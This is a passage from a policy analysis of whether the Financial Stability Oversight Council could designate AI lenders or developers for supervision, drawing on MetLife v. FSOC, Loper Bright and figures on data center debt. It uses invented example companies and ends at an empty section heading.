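The proposal lists weaknesses that commonly make a shock worse. AI borrowing could involve several of them, including heavy debt, reliance on short-term funding and dependence on a few large companies. The Council has added to the list sharp falls in asset values, which would cover a drop in the price of AI companies' shares or used chips. It has removed "destabilizing activities", a category it now considers circular.

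The proposal also describes four transmission channels through which trouble spreads. The companies and funds that lent Lender Y its $90 billion could lose money directly. Lender Y might have to sell loans quickly, pushing down the price of similar loans that others hold. Investors might pull out of other AI lenders simply because they resemble Lender Y. The fourth channel, the loss of a critical service, would apply only if market participants depended on Lender Y for something they could not get elsewhere at a similar price.

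After identifying a risk, the Council would ask existing regulators to deal with it. Bank regulators could restrict what banks lend to Lender Y, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could examine the funds that hold its debt. The Council could ask an agency in writing what it planned to do and set a deadline for the answer. It could also publish a formal recommendation under section 120 of the Act, but the agency would not have to follow it.

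If Lender Y had no financial regulator, none of these agencies could order it to borrow less. The Council could then ask Congress for a new law or consider designation. In 2019 the Council cited this kind of regulatory gap as an example of the "rare instances" in which it might designate a company. A chip-leasing company or private lender may therefore be a stronger candidate than an insurer holding the same AI loans, because state regulators already supervise the insurer.

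The Council would next begin Stage 1 and identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat. It generally expects them to take these steps within 180 days. Under the 2023 guidance, by contrast, the Council does not expect to advise a company on what to do or to delay a designation because of changes that the company has promised but not made. Lender Y could use the 180 days to raise more money from shareholders, replace short-term debt with longer loans or sell assets. That is a short time for such changes, since GE Capital needed almost three years after its designation to shrink enough for the Council to release it. Selling AI loans quickly could also cause the fall in prices that the Council wanted to prevent.

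If the problem remained, the Council would have to count slower economic growth and any harm to the company's "ability to innovate" as drawbacks of designation. Lender Y could argue that supervision would make data centers more expensive and hold back American AI. This argument would be strongest if Lender Y dominated the market, since borrowers would then have few other sources of credit. But its dominance would also make its failure more dangerous, so the Council would have to weigh that dominance both for and against designation.

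If remedies take 180 days and the hearing and final decision take another 120, the process would last about ten months, not counting the work with other regulators or the in-depth review in Stage 2. By then, most of Lender Y's $30 billion of short-term debt could have come due. The proposal would keep the emergency exception, and the Council might well need it for a company with this much short-term debt.

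### Where the guidance and the bill stand

The 2023 guidance remains in force for now. Staff presented the public comments on the proposal at the July 15 meeting, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The Council does not appear to have issued final guidance since then. The Treasury's account of the September 29 meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, records votes only on the budget and the previous minutes.

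Removing the 2019 conditions led to no new designations, which suggests that the members' willingness to act matters at least as much as the wording of the guidance.

According to CIGFO's July 2026 audit, the Council said its designations committee was idle because it had no company to consider. Two other committees had continued to monitor risks. The auditors accepted that the Council was meeting its duties under section 113, and suggested changing the designations committee's charter so that it is required to meet only during an in-depth review of a company. They declined to judge whether the 2023 guidance was adequate because the Council was about to replace it. Member agencies had told them that the 2023 process supported the Council's work on designation.

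On February 9, 2026, the House passed the FSOC Improvement Act (H.R. 3682), which would require the Council to consider alternatives before designating a company. Because the requirement would be in statute, a future Council could not remove it by rewriting its guidance, as the Council did in 2023. In March, the Investment Company Institute urged the Senate to pass the bill. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

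## MetLife v. FSOC and what a designation must prove

Of the four firms the Council designated, only MetLife sued, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. In March 2016 Rosemary Collyer, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., overturned the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. She agreed with the Council that MetLife was a financial company. But she found that the Council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to fall into distress, had assumed large losses without estimating them, and had refused to consider what designation would cost. An official who wanted to designate Lender Y, the invented company with $100 billion of AI loans, should expect the same objections.

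### The designation and the dissents

MetLife was the largest publicly traded insurer in the United States, with more than $900 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve supervised the group because it owned a bank. MetLife sold the bank in 2013, which ended federal supervision, and the Council began its review shortly afterwards. *Brief for Appellant* (Mizer, Phillips and colleagues, 2016), the government's opening argument on appeal, describes a seventeen-month review in which Council staff met the company about a dozen times and read more than 21,000 pages of its material. On December 18, 2014, the Council voted 9–1 for designation and gave its reasons in a 341-page decision.

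The Council relied only on the distress standard, and it expected the damage from MetLife's distress to spread in two ways.

Firms exposed to MetLife could lose money directly. The Council put exposures from MetLife's capital market business at $183 billion, including about $30 billion of securities backed by funding agreements, a form of debt that insurers issue. If MetLife defaulted on these agreements, up to 65 money market funds could "break the buck", meaning their shares would fall below the usual one dollar. Investors might then pull out of other funds, as they did after Lehman failed.

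MetLife might also have to sell assets quickly. Customers could cash in more than half of the $275 billion of liabilities in its general account, including $50 billion with little or no penalty. MetLife had also lent out securities for about $30 billion in cash, which it had invested in assets that were harder to sell. If too many people wanted their money back at once, MetLife's sales could push down the price of similar assets held by other firms. *Reply Brief for Appellant* (Mizer, Phillips and colleagues, 2016) explains that the Council ran 500 simulations, each with a different order of sales, and averaged the effects on prices.

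Roy Woodall, the Council's independent insurance expert, cast the only vote against designating MetLife. He shared some of the concerns about MetLife's business outside insurance, but disagreed with the majority about the likely effects of its distress and how well state regulators could respond. He wanted the Council to examine MetLife's activities under the other statutory standard. In his view, the majority had found it easier to "presume a massive and total insolvency first" and then speculate about the results.

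Adam Hamm, who represented the state insurance commissioners and had no vote, also objected, mainly because he thought the Council had undervalued state regulation. The U.S. Senate later printed both dissents in a hearing record. The director of the Federal Insurance Office, another nonvoting member, raised no concerns.

### MetLife's argument that it was not eligible

MetLife sued on January 13, 2015, according to the court record attached to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Notice of Appeal* (2016). Its first argument was that it was not a nonbank financial company. More than 30 percent of its assets and more than 25 percent of its revenue were abroad, and Section 4(k), the list of financial activities, refers to insuring "in any State" and to investments that comply with "relevant State law". If foreign insurance did not count as a financial activity, MetLife fell below the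 85 percent threshold for a nonbank financial company.

Collyer rejected the argument. MetLife had changed its reasoning about foreign investments during the case, and she held that it could not raise points it had never put to the Council. She added that the new points would have failed anyway. Congress requires only that assets be "related to" financial activities, and she read that phrase broadly enough to cover MetLife's foreign insurers.

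A lawyer might apply that broad reading to Developer X, the invented AI developer, by arguing that its chips are related to finance because they process some data for banks. That argument would be weak because MetLife's foreign subsidiaries were insurers, while Developer X uses the same chips mostly for customers outside finance.

### How likely was MetLife to fail?

In its 2012 guidance, the Council sorted the statutory factors into six categories. It said that three of them, covering leverage, liquidity and existing regulation, "seek to assess the vulnerability" of a company to distress. The other three dealt with the effect of that distress on everyone else. But when the Council designated MetLife, it said it was using all six to assess the effects of distress. According to Colodny Fass' *Financial Stability Oversight Council Names MetLife for Consolidated Supervision*, the Council stressed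 in its news release that the designation was not a finding that MetLife was likely to fall into distress.

Collyer held that the Council had changed its policy without admitting it. Under the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and has good reasons. The Council could not use that defense, because it had insisted throughout that nothing had changed. At the hearing its lawyer suggested that any change came with an explanation, but Collyer found none in the designation decision.

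On appeal, the government answered that vulnerability and likelihood differ. Mizer and colleagues compared the Council to an engineer who checks whether a building's foundations are weak in an earthquake without predicting when one will come. They also noted that the Council had examined all three categories in detail, finding, for example, that only one of MetLife's peers had a higher total leverage ratio. The Council had not estimated the likelihood of distress in its three earlier designations either, and MetLife knew this.

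The earthquake comparison is weaker than it looks because "material financial distress" in the Act is the company's own condition, which corresponds to the building's collapse rather than to the earthquake. An engineer who finds cracked foundations learns that a collapse is more likely. Collyer pointed out that the Council itself had written in 2012 that companies with high leverage and little regulation were "more likely to be more vulnerable".

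The government had a better argument from the statute. Congress told the Council to require supervision of companies that may pose risks "in the event of" their distress, which suggests that officials should assume the distress. Collyer did not hold otherwise; she held only that the Council had to follow its own guidance or explain why it was departing from it.

Some critics thought the Council should consider likelihood regardless of what it had promised. Macey (2015), a law professor who supported MetLife in the district court, told Congress that the Council had refused to ask whether its scenarios were "even remotely likely to occur". He considered this inconsistent with a basic principle of risk regulation.

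### Exposures are not losses

The Council had also said in 2012 that a threat to financial stability meant an impairment severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". Collyer found that the Council had never shown damage of that kind. It had mostly added up what others stood to lose if they recovered nothing, and written that they "could" suffer losses. She wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction." The Council did not say how large the losses would be, which institutions would have to cut back as a result, or how that would destabilize markets.

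Lender Y's creditors have an exposure of $90 billion, the amount it owes them. If its $100 billion of loans fell in value to $75 billion, the creditors would lose only $15 billion, or about 17 percent of what they were owed. Whether that loss endangered anyone would depend on who bore it. Five banks losing $3 billion each might cut their own lending, while hundreds of pension funds sharing the loss might be little affected.

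MetLife had asked the Council to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, meaning assets that its creditors could seize if it did not pay. The Council refused, reasoning that collateral makes direct losses less dangerous only by making asset sales more dangerous, since creditors who seized it might sell it quickly and push down prices. The judge replied that the danger then lay in the asset sales, and that the Council had measured neither effect.

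Mizer and colleagues defended the Council's method on appeal. They wrote that nobody can predict the course of a crisis in detail, and that there was little history to learn from because the largest US insurers to fail had held less than $15 billion in assets. The Council had allowed for recoveries on some exposures. It had also concluded that MetLife would be dangerous even if its capital market exposures were $90 billion, as the company estimated, instead of $183 billion.

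The lawyers called that $90 billion a direct loss, equal to about half a percent of US economic output. It was an estimate of exposure, so they repeated the mistake the judge had criticized. But the judge did not discuss the 500 simulations, which were an attempt to measure the effect of MetLife's own asset sales, so her statement that the Council had measured nothing was too sweeping.

In *Brief of Professors of Administrative Law and Financial Regulation as Amici Curiae*, Barr, Metzger and Jackson (2016) argued on behalf of 23 academics that the judge had required an impossible degree of precision. To estimate the losses precisely, regulators would have to predict how millions of investors would respond to MetLife's trouble and then to each other. The professors argued that courts should defer most when experts make predictions of this kind.

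They were right about precision, but even without it the Council could have given a range of losses for each main group of creditors and explained what each group would probably do next.

### The cost of designation

MetLife said that designation would impose billions of dollars in costs. According to MetLife's opening brief in the district court, its chief executive told the Council confidentially that MetLife had hired a firm to study breaking up the company if it was designated. The Council declined to weigh any of this, because the Act does not call for a cost-benefit analysis.

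Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court had decided in 2015, after the designation. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate power plants under part of the Clean Air Act if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The agency estimated that its rules would cost $9.6 billion a year but treated cost as irrelevant to whether it should regulate. The Court held that this was unreasonable because no regulation is "appropriate" if it does much more harm than good.

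Section 113 of Dodd-Frank also uses the word "appropriate". After listing ten factors, Congress told the Council to consider any other "risk-related factors" that it "deems appropriate". The judge reasoned that "appropriate" covers cost as long as cost is related to risk. She found that it is, because billions of dollars in new expenses could weaken MetLife and make financial distress more likely.

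The Council also argued that any costs would come later, from rules the Federal Reserve had not yet written. The judge rejected this argument too. The Council had said cost was irrelevant, not that it would consider cost later, and a court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time.

The government and the professors argued that the judge had misread the Act. They noted that none of the ten factors mentions cost, although Congress expressly required attention to costs elsewhere in Dodd-Frank. Congress had given the Council a detailed list of risks, unlike its open-ended instruction to the EPA. They also argued that by writing "deems appropriate", Congress left the choice of additional factors to the Council. Barr and colleagues added that the tools for estimating the costs and benefits of financial regulation were poor, though they acknowledged that some scholars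 believed better ones could be developed.

These are strong objections, and an appeals court might well have accepted them. Even on the judge's reasoning, cost matters only to the extent that it affects risk. If supervision cost Lender Y $1 billion a year, a tenth of its shareholders' $10 billion, the expense could plausibly weaken it. Higher interest rates for data center owners would also be a cost, but it is harder to see how they would make Lender Y more dangerous. The Supreme Court in *Michigan* did not require a formal analysis with a dollar value for every effect, and the Council lost because it refused to consider cost at all.

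### Which objections would still apply

The table separates what the judge drew from the statute from what she drew from the 2012 guidance, which the Council has since replaced.

| Objection | Source of the duty | Under the 2023 guidance, now in force | Under the 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Council did not assess the likelihood of distress | The 2012 guidance only | Largely disappears, because the Council no longer promises to assess it | Returns, because the Council would promise it again |
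| The Council assumed large losses | The 2012 definition of a threat | Probably survives in some form | Survives, and the Council would have to show "severe damage" |
| The Council ignored cost | The statute, as the judge read it alongside *Michigan v. EPA* | Survives if another judge agrees with her | The Council would have to do the analysis that it promised |

Strictly speaking, the objection about losses also rests on the guidance alone. But a court reviewing any designation asks whether the agency drew a reasonable conclusion from its evidence, so a judge would probably want the Council to explain how losses at Lender Y could harm the financial system, whatever definition it was using.

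The Financial Stability Oversight Council said in its 2023 guidance that a cost-benefit analysis is "not legally required", which contradicts the ruling in MetLife v. FSOC. A designation today that did not consider cost would invite a lawsuit on the same grounds.

The 2026 proposal would bring the Council closer to the MetLife opinion, as Sullivan & Cromwell points out. American Banker reports that Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, a Council member who supported the proposal, had worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer. If the Council adopts the proposal, a company fighting designation will have more grounds to sue, since it can challenge the Council for skipping any step it promised to take.

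The judge did not decide MetLife's other claims, so another company could raise them. MetLife had argued that the Council should have considered alternatives to designation. It also complained that it never saw the full record, and that the same officials had investigated the company and decided its case. The government replied that the Act did not require the Council to consider alternatives. It said that MetLife had received a 270-page explanation before its hearing, and that the law required the Council to keep other firms' information confidential.

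### The abandoned appeal and *Loper Bright*

The government appealed in April 2016, and the appeals court heard argument that October but did not rule on the designation. After the change of administration, the two sides asked the court to end the case in the Financial Stability Oversight Council and MetLife's *Joint Stipulated Motion to Voluntarily Dismiss Appeal* (2018). (The same court did rule in 2017 on a side dispute over sealed documents.)

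A district court's opinion does not bind other judges. If Lender Y sued, its lawyers would cite the MetLife ruling, but the judge could disagree with it, particularly on cost.

The judge would also have to apply newer law. In 2016 the government could still rely on *Chevron*, a 1984 decision under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must now decide questions of law for themselves, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Supreme Court Opens the Door* (2024) explains.

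*Loper Bright* affects designation most in the dispute over cost. The government can no longer fall back on the argument that the Council's reading of "risk-related" was reasonable even if it was not the best one. It could still win by persuading a judge that its reading is the best one. The phrase "deems appropriate" would help, because the Supreme Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that Congress can give an agency discretion.

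Under an older doctrine called *Skidmore* deference, a judge may also give weight to an agency's view if it is persuasive. The Supreme Court preserved that doctrine, as a former bank regulator told American Banker. However, a view's persuasiveness depends partly on whether the agency has held it consistently, and the Council rejected cost-benefit analysis in 2014, adopted it in 2019, dropped it in 2023 and proposed it again in 2026.

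*Loper Bright* would also make it harder to stretch the definition of finance to cover an AI developer. Congress authorized the Federal Reserve to write rules on when a company is predominantly financial, so courts would still give those rules weight. But a judge would decide independently whether answering general questions with an AI model could count as processing financial data.

Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, in *After Chevron*, warn against reading the decision too broadly. It concerns the meaning of statutes, so judges should still give the Council some deference on facts and predictions, such as whether a default at Lender Y would spread to its banks. The decision also does not govern deference to an agency's reading of its own guidance, which the Supreme Court had already narrowed in 2019, in *Kisor v. Wilkie*.

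### A checklist for a designation record

To have a good chance of surviving in court, the Council's written decision on a company such as Lender Y should contain the following.

1. A calculation showing that the company meets the 85 percent test, with each type of revenue or asset matched to an activity on the section 4(k) list.
2. A clear statement of which statutory standard the Council is using. The judge thought that much of the evidence on MetLife's connections suited the activities standard, which the Council had not invoked. For Lender Y, the Council could make separate findings under both.
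3. Findings on each of the ten statutory factors, including why existing regulators cannot deal with the danger.
4. A comparison with the guidance in force, step by step. Where the Council departs from it, the decision should admit the change and give reasons.
5. An assessment of how likely distress is, if the guidance calls for one. For Lender Y this could start with how far AI loans would have to fall to wipe out its capital, and whether it could replace $30 billion of debt within a year in a weak market.
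6. A range of losses for each main group of creditors, after collateral and likely recoveries.
7. An explanation of how those losses would spread, naming the types of firms that would have to cut lending or sell assets and the markets that would suffer.
8. A separate estimate of the effect of forced sales. If the Council counts the same collateral as a source of both direct losses and falling prices, it should explain how both could happen.
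9. An estimate of what designation would cost the company and whether that cost could weaken it. The Federal Reserve may not have written its rules yet, as it had not for MetLife, so the Council may have to work with a range of possible requirements.
10. Answers to the company's main evidence and to any alternatives it proposes, even though no court has yet held that the Council must consider alternatives.
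11. All of the Council's reasons, because its lawyers cannot supply new ones in court.

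## Whether an AI developer's failure would threaten the financial system

If Congress removed the 85 percent test so that the Council could designate Developer X, officials would have to show how the company's failure could damage the financial system. Based on the Council's transmission channels, they could examine who would lose money directly, what the company's assets would fetch in a hurried sale, and who relies on its service. They would also ask whether the failure would lead investors to pull out of other AI companies.

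The evidence so far supports concern about AI borrowing as a whole much better than a finding that any single developer threatens the financial system. Most of the known debt belongs to cloud companies, data center owners and the funds that lend to them. A developer's failure would hurt lenders mainly through those companies, so the damage would depend heavily on whether anyone else wanted the developer's data centers.

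### Where the debt sits

The Federal Reserve first looked closely at data center borrowing in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report. According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), none of the five previous editions had a section on the subject. The table compares the Fed's figures with an estimate that the Bank of England published two weeks later.

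| Measure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| New debt for advanced computing, 2026 to October | More than $680 billion | About five times the total for all of 2023 |
| Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | More than $1.1 trillion | Leaves out private loans, which are harder to count |
| Recorded debt of seven large technology companies | More than $800 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle |
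| Leases signed but not yet started | More than $1 trillion | The same seven companies |
| Guarantees and contract commitments | More than $2 trillion | The same seven companies |
| Exposure of the largest US banks | Close to $1 trillion | Technology companies, data center developers, special-purpose companies, private credit funds and utilities |
| Debt and other commitments of six cloud companies (Bank of England) | Just over $4 trillion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX |

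These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some obligations several times. The sources also disagree slightly on timing. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) dates the $800 billion of recorded debt to mid-year, while a Federal Reserve governor said in November that the companies would pass that level by year-end.

The $2 trillion includes take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer must pay for a good or service, such as electricity or computing, even if it goes unused. It also includes residual value guarantees, promises to make up the difference if chips or a building later sell for less than an agreed price. The Federal Reserve counted the most the companies could have to pay and did not discount payments due many years from now. Faisal (2026) points out in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that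 the Bank of England's total is not a forecast of losses either.

Several of the companies in the table build their own AI models, but they also have large businesses in advertising, software, retail or chips. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. An official writing a record on Developer X could therefore use these figures to describe the market, but would need the company's own accounts to describe its finances.

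Much of the borrowing takes place outside the large companies' accounts. In January 2026 four Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, described one such deal in a letter to Treasury Secretary Bessent (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Meta and Blue Owl, a private credit firm, set up a jointly owned company to build a data center called Hyperion. That company raised nearly $30 billion, mostly through debt that investors can trade. When the building is finished, Meta will rent it, and the rent will repay the investors. The senators objected that the arrangement makes Meta look less indebted than it is.

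Lenders accept these deals because a financially strong company backs the rent payments. The riskier parts of the debt go to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (investment funds that lend to smaller businesses) and other private lenders. Large banks are exposed both to data center companies and to some of the funds that lend to them, so a single default could affect the same bank through both exposures.

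Borrowing has grown faster than forecasters expected. The senators cited a 2025 estimate that AI companies would need $1.6 trillion of outside money by 2028, including $200 billion from ordinary corporate bonds and $800 billion from private credit. The Bank of England estimates that the large cloud companies alone will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Advanced computing now accounts for about 31 percent of new investment-grade debt from US nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

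### From a developer to its lenders

A developer can support a great deal of borrowing without owing much itself. It signs a long-term contract for computing, and the data center company uses the contract to persuade lenders to finance the building.

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, shows how one contract can connect several companies. According to the senators, OpenAI agreed to pay CoreWeave $22 billion for computing and received $350 million of CoreWeave's stock. CoreWeave had borrowed more than $14 billion and ran its data centers entirely on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia owned a significant stake in CoreWeave and had promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing through 2032. If OpenAI stopped paying, CoreWeave could ask Nvidia to pay for idle chips just as demand for new ones weakened.

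The price of insurance against default gives a rough idea of which companies investors considered fragile in late 2025. Insuring $10 million of debt for a year cost about $34,000 for Microsoft, $151,000 for Oracle and $640,000 for CoreWeave. If lenders expected to lose 60 percent of their money in a default, CoreWeave's price of 6.4 percent of the debt implies a chance of default of about 11 percent a year (6.4 ÷ 0.6). Investors' actual estimate was probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk.

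The economist Gary Smith argued in MarketWatch in November 2025 that OpenAI's failure would not bankrupt any of its creditors. The evidence supports him for the largest companies that deal with OpenAI, which could write off all their investments in model developers and cloud start-ups and stay in business. Cloud companies and chipmakers have put more than $100 billion into these firms, but this is a fairly small part of their balance sheets, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

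CoreWeave is a harder case for Smith's argument, because OpenAI's contract was worth more than CoreWeave's total debt. Even if Smith is wrong about CoreWeave, the argument about the financial system could still hold. A default on $14 billion of debt would hurt some lenders without threatening the largest banks. Lehman owed more than $600 billion when it failed, and much of that debt was short-term.

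Developer X is larger, so its failure makes a better test. Suppose it owes lenders $50 billion and pays $40 billion a year to a company that owns its data centers. That company spends $10 billion a year on running costs and $24 billion a year on payments on its own $150 billion of loans.

If Developer X failed and its direct lenders recovered 40 percent of their money, they would lose $30 billion. Any losses to the owner's lenders would depend on the rent new tenants were willing to pay.

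| New rent, compared with the old | Owner's annual income after running costs | Loan payments due | Loss to the owner's lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | $26 billion | $24 billion | None |
| 85 percent | $24 billion | $24 billion | None |
| 70 percent | $18 billion | $24 billion | About $38 billion, if rents stay that low |

If the buildings were re-let at 70 percent of the old rent, the owner's lenders would lose more than Developer X's own lenders did. At 90 percent, they would lose only any payments missed while the buildings stood empty. An official who looked only at Developer X's debts would miss the larger loss, but counting all $40 billion a year of its contracts as losses would overstate it.

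In a November 2026 speech on AI financing, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, one of the professors who had defended the Council during MetLife's appeal, said he was less worried about direct losses because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital. He was more worried about how hard it had become to tell who would bear the losses. In a panic, lenders who cannot tell which funds hold bad loans may avoid all of them.

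### What the chips and data centers would fetch

The Council worried about forced sales by MetLife because other firms held the same kinds of bonds. Few financial firms own AI chips, but many have made loans secured by them. If Developer X's creditors sold its chips at half the expected price, other lenders would have to mark down their own collateral and might refuse to renew their loans.

Estimates of how fast chips lose value differ. In a November 2025 letter, 22 House Democrats cited a Princeton blog post saying that companies may be spreading the cost of hardware over five or six years, although its realistic useful life may be one to three years (Office of Rep. Foster).

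The difference matters a great deal to a lender. Suppose Developer X bought $30 billion of chips two years ago and still owes $18 billion on them.

| Assumed life | Value after two years | Value in a forced sale, at 25 percent less | Lender's loss on $18 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $20 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion |
| Three years | $10 billion | $7.5 billion | $10.5 billion |

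House members gave several reasons to expect chips to have shorter useful lives. New chips may do the same work more cheaply, and better algorithms may reduce the computing a task needs. Companies also bought many of the first chips to train large models, and those chips may be less suited to running smaller ones.

However, an old chip keeps some value as long as it earns more than it costs to power and maintain. Members of a panel that advises the Federal Reserve Bank of New York said limited computing capacity was a near-term bottleneck, according to the *Minutes of the May 15, 2026, Financial Advisory Roundtable (FAR) Meeting* (2026). They also expected that running models might soon take more computing than training them. Even three-year-old chips can be sold during such a shortage.

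The panel also discussed the fiber-optic cables that telephone companies laid in the 1990s. The companies built more than they needed, and competition later drove prices down, but the cables remained useful for decades. AI chips would lose much of their value while their owners waited for demand to recover, though the buildings and power connections would last longer.

Chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies use as collateral. A guarantee protects the lender but moves the loss to the chipmaker, at a time when a flood of used chips would also lower the price of new ones. Barr similarly argued that large companies could bear losses when borrowers default and lenders sell the assets. Nvidia could probably absorb the losses from one developer's failure, but several failures at once would put much more strain on its guarantees.

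Some of the real estate risk falls on state and local governments. House members pointed to towns and states that have built their budgets or borrowing around data centers. A half-empty data center could leave a local government short of tax revenue, which would be a serious problem for its residents but would not threaten the national financial system.

### How far banks depend on a few models

Central banks have begun to treat shared AI suppliers as a source of risk. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that common technologies and providers were making financial firms more interconnected. Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, also drew attention to the small number of technology providers, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

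Barr described several ways AI could disrupt finance. Traders who rely on a few similar models could all react to news in the same way, and AI agents that move customers' money could speed up a bank run. *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (Coglianese, 2026) adds cyberattacks and market manipulation by self-learning algorithms. A profitable developer whose models work could cause all of these problems, so they would not support a finding that its financial distress threatens the financial system. They might support a finding under the Council's other standard, which concerns a company's activities.

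Under the distress standard, officials would have to show what would happen if Developer X's service stopped. A bank that uses the model to summarize documents could go without it for a week, but one that uses it to check payments for fraud in real time might have to delay payments or let more fraud through. Officials would learn little about these effects by counting Developer X's bank customers, so they would need to ask each large bank which tasks would stop and how soon.

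Regulators would also need to know how long a bank would take to switch to another company's model. Connecting to the new model can be quick, especially if the bank already buys both through the same cloud company. Testing it takes longer, because it may give different answers to the same questions and the bank has to check that it still follows lending and fraud rules. A bank that had tested a second model in advance could switch much faster.

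Rivals would also need enough computing capacity to take on the new customers. They might have little to spare during a shortage, but Developer X's failure would free the data centers it had been renting. If a rival could take over those leases along with the customers, the shortage would be brief. It could last longer if creditors argued over the chips or if the data centers had been set up for one company's software.

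Developer X's service might keep running after it filed for bankruptcy, since an ordinary company can often keep operating while it looks for a buyer. But it would need cash for electricity, rent and staff, perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year. If nobody lent it the money, the service could stop within weeks.

Under the Council's 2026 proposal, the loss of a service counts only if customers could not get a substitute at a similar price. Several companies sell comparable models, so the loss of Developer X's model would probably not count for most tasks today. It would be more likely to count if most large banks had built the same essential process around that model and none had a tested alternative.

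### When one failure changes the price of everything else

The senators' letter sets out the fullest version of the contagion argument. The first companies to fail might be specialized cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which have no other profitable business to fall back on. Their defaults would hurt private credit funds and other lenders. Investors would then expect less revenue across the AI industry and mark down the shares and debt of companies that had not missed a payment. Short-term lenders to funds with a lot of AI debt might refuse to renew their loans, forcing the funds to sell whatever they could.

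The senators also thought the companies would struggle to earn enough to repay their debts. AI companies spent about $400 billion on construction in 2025 and might have earned $60 billion in revenue. OpenAI expected annualized revenue of about $20 billion that year and was planning a $500 billion data center project called Stargate. These figures are a year old, and demand has grown since. In May 2026 members of the New York panel cited businesses that had already used up their annual AI budgets as an example of strong demand. They also discussed how much demand would remain if prices rose to cover the full cost of the service, but the minutes don't include an answer.

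Sceptics reply that a fall in share prices spreads less than a default on short-term debt. Shareholders who lose money cannot demand it back from the company, but short-term lenders can refuse to renew their loans. That may force the borrower to sell assets at once, and other lenders then have a reason to leave before the money runs out. When technology shares collapsed between 2000 and 2002, investors lost trillions of dollars and WorldCom, a telephone company with more than $100 billion in assets, went bankrupt, but the recession was mild and the banking system held up.

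Another test came in November 2026, when companies in the Nasdaq composite, an index heavy with technology shares, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week. The Bank of England found that some hedge funds had made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing, but that other markets were little affected. Prices partly recovered the following week. The absence of a wider crisis after a loss of that size is good evidence that the sceptics are right about shares, but it is little guide to what would happen if AI companies began to default.

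The debt also looks simpler than mortgage debt did in 2008. Members of the New York panel saw no sign of the complex layered securities that had spread mortgage losses in ways few people understood. They also noted that sovereign wealth funds, which invest governments' own money, had become large investors in AI infrastructure. These funds have few lenders who could suddenly demand repayment, so they can bear losses that might bring down a fund that had borrowed.

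Other parts of the market are less secure. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that hedge funds' borrowing is at its highest level since the Federal Reserve's data began in 2013 and is concentrated in a small number of funds. Business development companies have been limiting withdrawals while more money leaves than comes in. Those limits slow a run but can also prompt investors in similar funds to withdraw early. Barr feared that a sharp reversal would force hedge funds to sell quickly, and the Bank of England warned that in a more severe shock they might have to sell government bonds as well.

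A large fall in AI shares could also cause a recession without a financial crisis. One analyst quoted by the senators estimated that the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, would have been 25 percent lower without the AI boom. If AI shares fell sharply, households would have smaller savings and spend less, and companies would build fewer data centers. A recession would not by itself meet Dodd-Frank's requirement of a threat to financial stability.

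### One developer or the whole sector

Whether contagion justifies designating Developer X depends on why the company fails.

| Why Developer X fails | What happens to other AI companies | What supervising Developer X could have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud or bad management | Rivals gain customers and rent its data centers at close to the old price | It could have made the failure less likely, but the wider damage is small |
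| Investors discover from its accounts that AI earns less than they thought | Lenders demand higher interest from the whole sector | It might have brought the bad news out earlier, when companies had borrowed less |
| Demand for AI falls everywhere | Many companies fail together and data centers stand empty | Very little |

The contagion argument is strongest in the second case, where Developer X's failure would cause the wider fall by changing what investors believed about everyone else. In the third case, weak demand would bring down Developer X and its rivals together, and keeping Developer X alive would not help the others. The Council would have to distinguish between the two cases in a designation record, because it must find that the company's own distress could threaten the system.

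Supervising one developer would also leave most of the borrowing unaffected. If the Federal Reserve made Developer X hold more capital, its rivals could still sign the same contracts, and data center owners could still borrow against those contracts. Limits on what banks lend to data center owners, or on how funds finance their AI loans, would address more of the risk. Under its activities-based approach, the Council would try these measures first, and that approach makes good sense for AI debt.

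Designation might do more if one developer became the main tenant for much of the data center industry. Suppose half of all data center loans depended on Developer X's rent. If it failed, rivals could not fill all the empty buildings, and rents would fall even if demand for AI stayed the same. The first case in the table would begin to look like the third. Officials could justify treating a single developer as dangerous by showing how much debt its contracts supported, even if the company itself had borrowed little.

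### What officials have asked for and done

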